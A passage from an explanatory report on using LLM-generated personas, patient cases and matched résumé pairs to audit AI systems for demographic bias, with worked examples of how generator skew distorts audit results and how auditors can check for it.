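where $p$ is the real distribution of answers, $\hat p$ the simulated one, and $W$ the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. With two candidates, $W$ is just the error in the vote share, so a simulated 62% against a real 50% scores 0.88. How much the choice of tier mattered varied from topic to topic.

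### Separating the writer's bias from the respondent's

A leftward drift could come from the model that answers the questions instead of the personas it receives. Meta personas contain no generated text, so if the answering model stays the same, any change between meta and descriptive personas comes from what the generator added. Li and colleagues also gave each model's personas to all the other models, and the drift persisted. A researcher with biased personas therefore can't count on a different answering model to remove the drift.

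Li and colleagues go too far in calling the bias universal, because they also report that another model, Yi-34B-Chat, leaned strongly to the right when it simulated the 2020 election.

Using real attributes also doesn't remove the answering model's own lean. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) describes 5,000 simulated voters with attributes from the Korean census. In the 2025 presidential race, the model Qwen3 put the progressive candidate, Lee Jae-myung, 11.8 percentage points too high, while another model, EXAONE, put him 17.2 points too low.

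A larger American simulation used about 330,000 voters modelled on real social-media users. According to *General Decision Models* (2026), a model that outputs the probability of each choice, instead of writing an answer, predicted the winner in 47 of 51 states in the 2024 election. That was one more than the original version of the simulation, but the model's errors in vote share were about twice as large as the original's, and a partisan lean remained. Most states are safe for one party, so a simulation can be off by several points and still predict their winners correctly.

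The same caution applies to the success of the meta personas. When a description gives only age, sex, race and state, the state is a strong political cue, and models' training data contains a lot of information about how states vote. The simulated electoral map can therefore be nearly right even if the model is poor at predicting how a 60-year-old Hispanic woman in Ohio would vote.

Li and colleagues' tiers add detail and invention together, and no tier adds the same amount of real detail for comparison, so their results don't show that short personas are always better. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) provides part of that comparison, using attributes of real individuals. More complete profiles brought the simulated distribution closer to the real one, while simulating more people mainly reduced random noise. A few attributes carried most of the predictive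 information. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is indirect, but together they suggest that the harm comes from invented detail.

### Correct totals, wrong combinations

Profiles filled from official statistics can still describe implausible people. Statistical offices often publish each attribute separately, as a margin, such as the number of women or the number of engineers. Sampling from the margins one at a time loses the connections between attributes. Li and colleagues give the example of a person who earns $500,000 a year and can't afford health insurance.

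Here is an invented workforce of 200 people:

| | Engineer | Nurse | Teacher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Men | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 80 | 60 | 60 | 200 |

Suppose a generator is given only the totals and draws sex and occupation separately. On average it produces 40 engineers, 30 nurses and 30 teachers of each sex. Every total is still correct, but there are twice as many female engineers and three times as many male nurses as there should be.

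Cramér's V measures how strongly two such attributes are connected, from 0 for no connection to 1 for the strongest possible:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \cdot \min(k-1,\; r-1)}}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, and $r$ and $k$ are the numbers of rows and columns. $O$ is the count in a cell, and $E$ is the count expected if the attributes were unrelated. In the table above, the engineers' two cells each differ from the expected 40 by 20 and contribute 20²/40 = 10. The nurses' cells each contribute 20²/30 = 13.3, and the teachers' cells contribute nothing. The sum, $\chi^2$, is 46.7. With two rows and three columns, the smaller of $k-1$ and $r-1$ is 1, so $V$ = √(46.7/200) = 0.48. The workforce drawn from the totals has a $V$ of 0.

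Something similar happened in a set of one million synthetic Koreans that NVIDIA released in April 2026. In *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, Bae (2026) found that the set closely matched official figures for age, sex and province, but that the connection between sex and occupation was much too weak, with a $V$ of 0.209 against 0.362 in the official data. Women made up 39.5% of the synthetic managers but 18.8% of the real ones, and 29.3% of the synthetic plant and machine operators but 9.7% of the real ones. The size of the gap depends on how one sorts 2,120 job titles into official categories. Under the alternatives Bae tried, the connection had 58% to 73% of its real strength.

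According to NVIDIA's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study affect occupation independently of one another. Bae used such statements to choose which combinations to check. The military records were even less accurate than the jobs. Korean men have to serve, and Bae estimates that 26% to 29% of those aged 19 to 22 are on active duty at any time, but only 1.1% of the synthetic men aged 19 to 25 were. In the American version of the dataset, about half of construction labourers are women, compared with about 4% in reality.

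These errors make the sexes too similar, so a language model's stereotypes are unlikely to have caused them. Song and Hong (2026) explain in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* that a statistical model assigned the attributes and a language model only wrote the accompanying descriptions. A simplifying assumption in an ordinary statistical model can distort a synthetic population as badly as a language model can.

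Song and Hong examined the same million records and reached a much more favorable conclusion because they looked at a different combination of attributes. They compared the shares of 204 groups defined by sex, age and province, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. The distance from the resident register for April 2026 was 1.81 percentage points. This means that the share of any combination of these groups is off by at most 1.81 points, which is about the margin of error of a survey of 2,900 people. The distance from the 2024 census of Korean nationals was 0.56 points.

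A publisher's claim that its personas match the census is hard to assess unless the publisher lists the combinations of traits it checked and the date of the census figures. Checking is cheap where official tables exist, and Bae spent only about $14 on language model calls for a whole audit. Reweighting the records to current totals, as Song and Hong did, can correct the distributions of sex, age and province, but not the answers a model then gives.

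### Attributes that the model picks itself

If the researcher leaves an attribute open, the model determines the make-up of the population, and different models produce different populations. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gave models only a set of answers to a personality test and asked for a matching persona. Llama models produced more men, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 produced more women, and GPT-4o made 29% of its personas non-binary.

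A model given accurate statistics may still not follow them. *Evaluating LLM Simulators as Differentially Private Data Generators* (2026) describes a system that generated personas and their transactions from summary statistics of real financial data. About 80% of the personas were retired, compared with about 50% of the real people, though the sex distribution was accurate. The model reproduced patterns that matched common expectations and lost surprising ones, such as heavy spending by young people or late-night purchases.

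*When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026), from the travel-technology company Amadeus, reports the widest survey of these habits, the Persona Brainstorm Audit. The researchers asked 12 models, nine from OpenAI and three from Mistral, to "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles", each with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. They repeated the request until they had 10,000 different profiles from each model, 120,000 in all. They then used GPT-5, with human checks, to group the models' varied wordings into common categories.

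Cao and colleagues paired each of the first four attributes with each of the last four and calculated Cramér's V for each of the 16 resulting dimensions. A raw $V$ is hard to compare between tables of different sizes, so they rescaled it by the usual thresholds for small, medium and large associations. A score above 1 means the association exceeds the threshold for "large". That threshold is a raw $V$ of 0.29 when the smaller of $k-1$ and $r-1$ is 3. It is 0.5 when the smaller is 1, as in the invented workforce, which would score just under 1.

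Newer models were not consistently fairer by this measure. Averaged over the 16 dimensions, OpenAI's main models first improved and then got worse:

| Model | Mean score | Gender and occupation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.803 | 0.995 |
| GPT-4 | 0.707 | 0.803 |
| GPT-4o | 0.678 | 0.939 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.838 | 0.998 |
| GPT-5 | 0.950 | 1.066 |

Larger models did not consistently score better. The smallest model scored best in the GPT-5 and Mistral families, while the largest scored best in the GPT-4.1 family. Most models linked gender strongly to occupation and interests, but only moderately to education and social class. They placed gay, lesbian and bisexual people in creative jobs and seldom in engineering. Instructing the models to avoid stereotypes and represent diverse people did not significantly improve results on any of the 16 dimensions.

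These scores measure how far attributes are from being independent. A $V$ of 0 between sex and occupation suits a matched-pair audit but not a simulated survey, which needs to reproduce the real association. NVIDIA's synthetic Koreans would look fairer than the real Korean workforce by Cao and colleagues' measure, but Bae's measure counts the same number as an error. GPT-5's higher score could mean that its personas are more realistic, and only a comparison with labour statistics could rule that out.

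The wording of the request also matters. A model asked for 20 "diverse" people at once can make each one different from the rest, but it has no others to compare with when it writes one person at a time. The scores therefore apply to brainstorming a group in one request and may not carry over to a pipeline that requests each profile separately.

### Patient cases

Medicine offers a better test than brainstorming because researchers know roughly who gets which disease. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to describe patients with 18 conditions, running ten differently worded prompts 100 times each for every condition. Of the 1,000 sarcoidosis patients it described, 966 were Black, 835 were female and 810 were both. Sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that is more common in women and in people of African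 descent.

In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with two models that reason in text before they answer, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and generated 36,000 cases. They defined misrepresentation as a group's share of the generated cases minus its share of real US patients in published studies. For example, if 60% of the generated HIV patients were Black and the real figure were 40%, misrepresentation would be +20 percentage points. The table gives the median misrepresentation over the 18 conditions, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

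| Patients | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |

The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions (78%) for o3-mini and in 16 (89%) for DeepSeek-R1. The shares of men and women were off by that much in 10 conditions for o3-mini and 12 for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4 had errors this large in 12 conditions for race and 12 for gender, so reasoning did not help. The comparison with GPT-4 is loose because Docking and colleagues took its figures from the earlier publication and did not run it again. Zack and colleagues also picked several of the 18 conditions because they affect some groups more than others, so the set is not a random sample of medical conditions.

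Always choosing the most likely patient can't explain the excess of Black patients. High blood pressure is more common among Black Americans, but most Americans who have it are not Black. The models seem to treat a higher rate of disease in a group as if it meant that most patients belong to that group. If a group makes up 13% of the population and gets a disease three times as often as everyone else, it accounts for only about 31% of the patients. Docking and colleagues read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 20 of its cases and found phrases such as "more prevalent in" but no figures. That fits this explanation, though 20 cases is a small sample.

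For gender, by contrast, both models exaggerated the existing majority, whether male or female. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* reports that GPT-4 made 901 of 1,000 heart-failure patients men, even though men are only about half of real patients. GPT-4o did better but still generated too many men for 73% of the conditions and too many women for the rest.

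*Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* reports racial skew in synthetic health records from all seven models it covers, though the direction of the skew varies by disease and model. Having models write cases is also common. Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, reviewed 72 studies in which models wrote teaching cases. Most used fairly simple prompts, and few supplied outside reference material. Bias was among the recurring faults.

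Prompt instructions are a poor way to correct the mix of patients a model generates. Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group, but the shares of patients by race and sex hardly changed. When they told it to avoid bias, it produced too many women and too many Black patients for every disease. It is safer to draw each patient's race and sex from published figures with ordinary software, then have the model write the rest of the case. This corrects the shares, although the race and sex in the prompt can still change how the model describes the symptoms.

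### What a skewed population does to an audit

Suppose an auditor uses generated cases to test a diagnostic tool and compares its accuracy for Black and White patients. The tool ignores race. It diagnoses disease A correctly 90% of the time and disease B 70% of the time, whoever the patient is. But the generator associates disease B with Black people, so the test population looks like this:

| | Disease A | Disease B | Correct diagnoses |
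|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Black patients | 20 | 80 | 18 + 56 = 74 |
| 100 White patients | 80 | 20 | 72 + 14 = 86 |

The 12-percentage-point gap in the audit is due entirely to the mix of diseases. The same mechanism can hide a real bias. If the generator gave the easier disease mainly to Black patients and the harder one mainly to White patients, in the same proportions, a tool that was 12 points less accurate for Black patients on each disease would score 74% for both groups and pass the audit.

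Comparing patients within each disease removes the distortion, but the generator may not have written enough patients from each group. Of the thousand sarcoidosis cases GPT-4 wrote, only 34 describe patients who are not Black. Even if all 34 belonged to one group and the tool got 80% of them right, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 13 points. The auditor can generate more cases until each group is large enough, as long as the auditor, not the model, assigns each patient's race.

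Correct prevalence matters less in a matched-pair audit, where each case appears once for every group, so every group has the same mix of diseases. It matters a great deal for figures that describe the whole population, such as a tool's overall accuracy or the number of patients it would send home by mistake. If 90% of the generated heart-failure patients are men, the overall figure mostly reflects how well the tool works for men.

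### Profiles built from real careers

Two recent projects on hiring did not use language models to write the profiles. Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025), in *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, asked people in Europe to donate their CVs and details such as age, religion and disability. The campaign collected 1,211 usable CVs between June 2023 and May 2024. Staff removed names, addresses and photographs by hand, and software translated the CVs into English and split them into entries.

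A program then assembled 1,730 new CVs from the entries. The user specifies an occupational sector, years of experience and at least one personal attribute. The program checks how many entries such people typically list, then combines degrees, jobs and skills from matching donors so that their subjects and dates are consistent. It also swaps in universities and employers from other suitable donors. Finally, a research assistant rated each CV for coherence and kept those that scored at least 4 out of 5.

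This approach took a year of collecting and a lot of manual work, and the resulting collection reflects who donated. Donors submitted 78% of the forms in Spanish. Computing, engineering and office workers were over-represented, and there were few manual workers, who may seldom need a CV. Disabled people, ethnic minorities and LGBTQ+ people were over-represented compared with the European workforce, which is useful in a fairness test but makes the collection unrepresentative of job applicants.

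The rules that protect donors also reduce variety somewhat. The program builds a CV only if more than 20 donated CVs match the request. Only 1,211 CVs were donated, so many combinations of several attributes have too few matches, and these combinations often describe the people for whom an auditor has the least data. The program's estimates of section length have a problem much like that of the Korean personas. It estimates length separately for women, for lawyers, for people in their thirties and so on, then combines the estimates, which loses anything peculiar to women lawyers in their thirties. The coherence check removes more variety by excluding careers such as that of a chief executive who later works as an accounting assistant. Real people do have careers like that, and screening software may well misjudge them.

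Donated career histories also preserve past discrimination. If employers passed over women for promotion, women's CVs list fewer senior jobs, and CVs modelled on theirs will too. An auditor who wants to know how software treats real applicants should keep that difference, but isolating the effect of a name requires assigning names at random, regardless of the donor's sex.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, started from OpenResume, a public set of about 3,000 career histories derived from anonymised résumés. Each history lists a person's jobs and how long each one lasted, but not the tasks involved. The researchers therefore copied task descriptions word for word from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They gave each job four tasks: one analytical, one managerial, one technical and one social. This produced 1,073 résumés covering 232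 job titles, and the researchers added names to the résumés afterwards.

This method is much cheaper than a donation campaign because the data already exist. As in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, adding the names last keeps the text from varying with sex or race. But standard descriptions make applicants alike in a new way, because everyone who has held a given job is described with phrases from the same short official list, and nobody boasts, undersells themselves or mentions an achievement. An audit with these résumés can't show how software treats a badly written application from a capable person.

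Nghiem and colleagues also lost nearly two thirds of the histories. Only 2,413 had jobs that all matched a category in the American system, and more dropped out because O*NET listed too few tasks or the person had held fewer than two jobs. The remaining résumés therefore include nobody applying for a first or second job. A language model could write résumés for these missing applicants, but then only the least experienced people would have model-written résumés, and the auditor could not tell whether the software was reacting to their inexperience or to the model's writing style.

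## Building matched pairs that differ only in the protected attribute

A language model that writes or rewrites the two versions of a matched pair can easily change more than the protected attribute. A short formula shows how the extra changes distort an audit and why testing more pairs doesn't correct the distortion.

### The gap formula

Suppose an evaluator scores a woman's and a man's version of the same résumé, and the auditor subtracts the man's score from the woman's. The result is

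$$\text{measured gap} = T + B \times D$$

Here $T$ is the evaluator's response to the signal of sex itself, and $B$ is the number of points it gives per unit of qualification. $D$ is the unintended difference in qualification between the two versions (the woman's minus the man's). The auditor wants to know $T$ but observes only the total.

Imagine an evaluator that gives 2 points for each year of experience, and a generator that gives women one year less than men:

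| How the evaluator treats sex | $T$ | $B \times D$ | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 2 × (−1) = −2 | −2 |
| Favours women by 2 points | +2 | 2 × (−1) = −2 | 0 |
| Favours men by 2 points | −2 | 2 × (−1) = −2 | −4 |

Because the generated women have shorter careers than the men, the fair evaluator appears to penalise women. The evaluator that favours women appears fair because the difference in career length exactly cancels its bias, and the one that favours men appears twice as biased as it is.

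The cancelling case is realistic. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test by Rozado of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred women, though it adds that the direction of the preference may depend on the framing of the task and the wording of the job description. If an auditor tested such a model with résumés that gave women shorter careers, the audit would understate the preference or miss it.

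Over many pairs, the average gap is $T$ plus $B$ times the average $D$. If $D$ varies at random around zero, the errors mostly average out. A standard deviation of one year in $D$ adds 2 points of noise to each pair, but only 0.2 points to the average of 100 pairs. If the generator consistently shortens women's careers, averaging a million pairs will give a very precise estimate that is still biased. The auditor has to measure $D$ separately and then remove it or subtract its effect.

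The formula leaves out changes that are unrelated to qualification but may still affect a score, such as a warmer tone. *VoirDire* (2026), which is about models that grade text, includes them by splitting the difference between two versions into the intended change, accidental changes to the quality being judged, other side effects of the rewriting, and noise.

### How ChatGPT wrote women's and men's careers

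$D$ can be largest when a model writes each version from scratch. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined résumés written this way for 54 occupations. GPT-4o mini, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, wrote them in June 2024. The main experiment used 16 women's names and 16 men's names, which the researchers had matched for popularity, familiarity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. The model wrote 20 résumés for each name in each occupation, 34,560 in all. In two smaller sets the prompt contained no name, and in one of these the model also had to state the applicant's gender.

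On average, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less relevant experience. Résumés with no name or gender fell between the two in age and experience. When the model chose the gender itself, the men were still 1.3 years older. US Census figures show no systematic age gap between men and women in the workforce, so the model was probably not copying a real difference. But the census doesn't give ages by sex within each occupation, so it can't be used to check each of the 54 occupations.

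The same model then scored 39,560 résumés from all three sets on a scale from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.27 between age and score, and scores rose more with age for men than for women. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men. The Science News article *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* therefore oversimplifies when it opens by saying that the model ranked women as less qualified.

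The writing phase is strong evidence about the model as a generator. The researchers assigned the names, so only the names could consistently make the women's careers shorter. The scoring phase is much weaker evidence about the model as an evaluator, because the men and women it scored had different careers. The statistical analysis adjusted for age, occupation and name, but not for the rest of each résumé. If the model gave older men more senior jobs than older women, an evaluator that ignored sex would still have scored the older men higher. To isolate $T$, a researcher would have to swap the name on each finished résumé and have the model score it again.

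How much the missing years lower a score also depends on the evaluator. In this analysis, each extra year of age added about 0.04 points on a 100-point scale, so 1.6 years accounts for less than a tenth of a point. Screening software that rewards experience more heavily would produce a larger gap from the same résumés. Guilbeault and colleagues wanted to know what happens when one tool both writes and ranks applications, so they were right to measure the combined effect. An auditor of the ranking tool needs to separate the effect of how the résumés were written from the effect of how they were ranked.

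### Rewriting, inserting and swapping

An auditor can limit $D$ by limiting what the model writes once it knows the person's group.

| Method | Text the model writes knowing the group | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write each version from scratch | All of it | Careers differ between groups |
| Have a model add the signal to a fixed base | The whole résumé again, under instructions to change only the signal | Small unrequested edits |
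| Insert prepared phrases into a fixed base | None | The phrases may imply merit as well as identity |
| Swap the name only | None | Names signal few attributes |

Swapping names makes $D$ zero by construction. Gao and colleagues swapped names to vary sex as well as race, using 48,048 pairs in which a man and a woman had the same education, work history and age. But a name can't show that someone has a disability, and it indicates age only roughly.

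Prepared phrases can signal more than the protected attribute. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) uses résumés whose professional text is identical in every version, then adds a name, a title such as "Mr.", pronouns, an opening adjective, an affiliation, a phrase about leadership and a sentence about colleagues. The versions differ in length by at most 1.3 words on average, but they may not be equally flattering. The opening adjective changes with the group, and the White man's version begins "A strong, seasoned professional". A gap in results between groups could therefore come from the praise rather than the name, unless the auditor varies the two independently.

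Having a model rewrite the base text is the most flexible and least controlled of the methods that start from a fixed text. *RATE* (2024), which deals with models that score other models' answers, offers a partial remedy for edits the model wasn't asked to make. Applied to résumés, the method would have the model rewrite a man's résumé as a woman's, then rewrite the result as a man's again. The auditor would compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. Suppose the model polishes whatever it rewrites, which adds 3 points. A fair evaluator scores the original at 70 and the woman's version at 73, which looks like a bias towards women. If the second rewrite adds little further polish, it also scores about 73, and the gap disappears.

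This cancels only the changes the model makes in both directions. If it removes a year of experience when it writes a woman and restores the year when it writes a man, the two rewrites still differ by a year.

### The ManpowerGroup method

The method that Yashwant and colleagues published in August 2026 is a detailed example of rewriting from a fixed base. It works as follows:

1. The auditor lists the identities to test, or a model proposes them.
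2. In one request, a model writes all the identity-free base résumés. Some suit the job, and others deliberately do not.
3. For each base, the model receives the full text and writes all the variants at once, under instructions to change only the signs of identity.
4. Another model translates the résumés into the chosen language, and an optional further step lists the protected characteristics that a reader could infer.
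5. A model condenses each résumé into fields such as role, skills and education. A smaller model then converts the condensed text into numbers, and the software ranks applicants by how closely they match the job description.

The unsuitable applicants help the audit detect software that raises the score of everyone with a certain identity. Such software would keep that group's suitable applicants on the shortlist, so an audit with only suitable applicants would miss the bias.

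The worked example has five jobs, 100 base candidates and ten versions of each candidate. Yashwant and colleagues calculated nine measures for each version. Of the 90 results, 86 passed, none failed and four fell into a middle band marked for investigation. Three of the four measured the overall quality of the ranking, and one of these was for the neutral baseline, which has nothing to do with bias. The fourth was for the version that made each candidate an older woman with a disability, where ranks moved by an average of 5.3 places out of 100.

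These results are weak evidence about the effect of sex or any other single characteristic. The stated design adds one characteristic at a time, but each of the nine variants in the example changes between two and four. One variant is an older woman who lives far away and speaks English as well as French. A second language is a qualification for many jobs, and age often goes with experience, so the variants differ somewhat in qualifications, which the method is supposed to hold constant. The condensing step may also explain why average scores changed so little, since the fields it extracts don't include a name.

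The rank changes lack a point of comparison too. The measure counts every movement, up or down, so any rewording increases it. Between 84% and 92% of the top ten stayed in the top ten when the version changed, but the comparison figure of 100% comes from matching the baseline with itself. *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes a better comparison, which is to measure how much harmless rewording changes the output and check whether the attribute changes it more.

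Yashwant and colleagues recognise that an instruction to preserve qualifications is not enough, so they also check for drift by taking the absolute difference between a variant's score and its base's score for the same job. But the audit uses the same score, so the check measures the size of $T + B \times D$, the gap that the auditor is trying to explain. It therefore cannot distinguish a biased evaluator from a careless rewrite, and in the cancelling example it would be zero.

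They also caution that adding an identity "could, in principle, introduce stereotyped or unrealistic framing", and they recommend that people review a sample of the variants or compare them with hand-written ones. They compared some generated résumés with real ones for the same role, but describe the comparison as directional and not rigorous. All the figures come from a single run, which they present as an illustration and not as a finding about any deployed system.

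### Human checks on generated pairs

Having people check the pairs is an obvious safeguard, but its effectiveness depends on what they check. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models that identify patients' social circumstances, such as unemployment or lack of transport, from medical notes. Privacy rules kept them from sending real notes to ChatGPT, so they used GPT-3.5 to write sentences in the same style. They then used GPT-4 to insert a race or ethnicity and a gender into some of these sentences. For example, "widower" could become "Hispanic widower".

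People then reviewed the results and found 419 sentences that mentioned a social circumstance, of which 253 mentioned a harmful one. Guevara and colleagues don't report how many sentences GPT-4 started with, so the share that passed is unknown. The closest figure is from an earlier step, where reviewers found a social circumstance in 480 of 538 generated sentences (89%), but that rate is for the original sentences, not the insertions.

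The insertion was also incomplete, since 74 of the 419 sentences have no recorded gender even though the instructions asked for one in every sentence. The reviewers counted the sentences that still belonged to a category, which is a looser requirement than having nothing else change.

ChatGPT changed its classification in 21.5% of pairs when demographic words were inserted, compared with 14.3% for a smaller model that Guevara and colleagues had trained for the task. ChatGPT was also more likely to change its answer when the inserted words described a woman than when they described a man. This comparison between women and men is more informative than the 21.5% figure because both insertions lengthen the sentence. The 21.5% figure comes from comparing sentences with and without the extra words, so some of those changes might have occurred with any added adjective.

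Checking becomes harder as the number of pairs grows. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built a testing tool called CAFFE from a public collection of 1,508 pairs of stereotyped sentences. GPT-4o mini reduced each pair to a topic and two groups, such as emotional sensitivity, gay men and straight men. Two of the researchers checked all 1,508 triples against the original sentences and corrected the faulty ones. For example, the model gave "attribution of behavior to identity" as the topic of a pair about a drunk driver's race, and they changed it to "driving under the influence". The checking took five one-hour meetings, or about 12 seconds per triple.

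GPT-4o mini then turned each triple into 12 pairs of prompts for each of four kinds of request, for a total of 72,384 pairs. The researchers reviewed only part of this output and did not report a pass rate. *SCOPE* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026) later used the same triples to produce a dataset of 120,640 pairs. As before, the validation covers the triples, and the paper reports no human review of the finished pairs. The researchers instructed the generator to give both prompts in a pair the same meaning, as in the ManpowerGroup method.

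The pairs in SCOPE are short, which limits the opportunities for error. For example, one question is how ease of employment affects men, and its partner is the same question about women. Checking a random sample would also take little work. If reviewers found no fault in 300 randomly chosen pairs, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%, although 1% of SCOPE is still about 1,200 pairs.

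Even when a pair differs only in the protected attribute, different answers aren't necessarily unfair. A good answer about how unemployment affects men may differ from one about women. CAFFE counts a failure when the similarity between two answers is below 0.9, and GPT-4o mini's failure rate was 75% with one measure of similarity but at most 6.3% with another. The researchers chose the measure that flagged the most failures. They acknowledge that some differences may be appropriate and leave the final judgement to the person running the test.

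### Sex that survives anonymisation

Two profiles can match in qualifications while their wording still carries traces of each person's group. Leininger, Veit and colleagues looked for such traces in German résumés in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026). They took 30 anonymous profiles from a job-matching service and combined each with 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women. Every applicant was 40 years old, and each man shared a surname with a woman. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of the open model Qwen 3 each wrote 1,200 résumés from these combinations.

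The researchers then removed names and personal details and neutralised the German word forms that show a person's sex, so that *Beraterin*, a female consultant, became *Berater*. They trained a simple program to guess the sex and ethnicity behind each résumé from the remaining words. They kept all résumés from the same profile together in either the training set or the test set, so the program couldn't succeed by memorising profiles.

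The program guessed sex correctly for 82.5% of GPT-4o mini's résumés, 87.7% of Gemini's and 67.0% of the middle-sized Qwen model's, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the same three models, its accuracy at telling German from Turkish names was at or near chance (50.0%, 52.1% and 50.0%). The highest accuracy in telling these names apart was 56.6%, for the largest Qwen model's résumés.

Most of the clues to sex were small choices between near-synonyms. All three models used *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist, more often for women. GPT-4o mini used the gendered word *Fachmann* more often for men, and Gemini did the same with *Profi*. The middle-sized Qwen model also mentioned sport and being results-oriented more often for men, which is closer to a stereotype.

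Leininger and colleagues found that men's and women's résumés were about equally long, as were German and Turkish ones. The models did not consistently use more words for ambition and assertiveness when describing men, or more words for warmth and cooperation when describing women. An auditor who checked only length and stereotyped words would have passed these résumés, although a simple program could identify the person's sex from most of them.

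The women's résumés were not necessarily worse. *Fachkraft* and *Fachmann* describe the same level of skill, so $D$ may be close to zero. But an evaluator could respond to the difference in wording, and the auditor could mistake this for a response to the name. The study didn't test whether any screening system responds to the wording. Its findings may also depend on German, where a writer often has to choose between a gendered and a neutral word for the same job. A program that analyzes individual words could also miss a one-year difference in career length, which is the kind of difference that Guilbeault and colleagues found.

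### What to hold fixed

All these methods depend on the auditor knowing which differences are unintended. But race and sex can affect where people live, which schools they attend and whether they take career breaks, so it isn't obvious that these details should stay the same when the race or sex on a résumé changes.

The argument for keeping the whole record fixed is that an employer chooses between records, and two people with the same record should get the same treatment however they came by it. Fixing the record also avoids having to guess how much schooling or career breaks would change with the protected attribute. A language model is an unreliable source for that estimate. GPT-4o mini portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men, although women in the American workforce are about as old as men.

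A test with fixed records misses any penalty for circumstances that race or sex helped to create, such as a career break or a school in a poor neighbourhood. This objection underlies counterfactual fairness. Equal records also may not indicate equal ability, since a person who reached the same job from a worse school may have needed more talent to get there.

Someone who wants the record held fixed regards any $D$ in the gap formula as contamination, while someone who wants to know how software affects men and women as they are regards a realistic $D$ as part of the answer. Both would want to exclude a $D$ that the generator invented.

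An auditor can serve both purposes by varying sex and the disputed feature independently. Suppose an evaluator gives these invented scores to four versions of one résumé:

| | No career break | Career break |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 80 | 77 |
| Woman | 80 | 75 |

The evaluator gives the man and woman in a matched pair the same score if neither has taken a career break, but scores the woman 2 points lower if both have, because it penalises women more than men for the same break. If labour statistics show that 10% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants have taken a break, the average scores are 79.7 for men and 78.5 for women, a gap of 1.2 points.

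If a career break lowered everyone's score by 3 points, every matched pair would show a gap of zero, but the average woman would still score 0.6 points lower than the average man. No choice of test profiles can settle whether that is unfair, because the answer depends on whether a break predicts how well a person will do the job, and on who should bear the disadvantage if it does. Testing every combination of sex and five other yes-or-no features also takes 64 versions of each résumé, so auditors have to pick the few features that matter most.

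### Checking the pairs before the audit

Matched pairs can be imperfect. *VoirDire* says of its own rewrites that unintended effects need to be small relative to the intended one. If an auditor wants to detect a bias of 1 point and the evaluator gives 2 points per year of experience, a half-year difference in average experience has as large an effect as the bias itself, so the averages would have to match much more closely than that.

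The easiest check is to compare the text outside the edit. A program masks the words that are supposed to differ, such as names and pronouns, and lists everything else that changed. The auditor can then reject any pair in which "led a team" has become "supported a team". When a model has written both versions from scratch, there is no common text to compare, but the auditor can extract dates, degrees and job titles and compare the averages for each group, which is essential because a one-year difference within a single pair looks like ordinary variety.

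Some changes affect how qualified a person seems without altering any date or title. To detect them, the auditor can remove the identity signals and ask people who know the job to score each résumé. No rater should see both versions of a profile, since that would reveal what is being tested. The average difference in scores between the two versions estimates the effect of $D$ without including the evaluator's response to the identity signals. If the difference within a pair typically varies by 10 points on a 100-point scale, raters have to score about 400 pairs to estimate the average to within 1 point. A language model could rate the résumés more cheaply, but it might respond to the same irrelevant wording as the evaluator.

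The last check, copied from Leininger and colleagues, is to remove the signals and test whether a program can still guess the group. The auditor has to test the program on profiles that it didn't see in training and allow for luck. With 240 independent test résumés, a program that guesses at random will often score between 44% and 56%. If the score is clearly higher, the auditor can use the words that the program relied on to find passages to inspect, though the score doesn't prove that one group looks better qualified. A score near 50% is less reassuring when the program is simple, because a language model under audit may pick up patterns that a count of single words misses.

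## Telling the audited model's bias from artefacts of the test

Even when the matched pairs are sound, an audit's result can depend on which model wrote the text, the order in which the evaluator reads the candidates, whether the evaluator may declare a tie, and whether it scores each candidate or picks one. Some of these effects are as large as the demographic gaps auditors are trying to measure.

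### Self-preference in hiring

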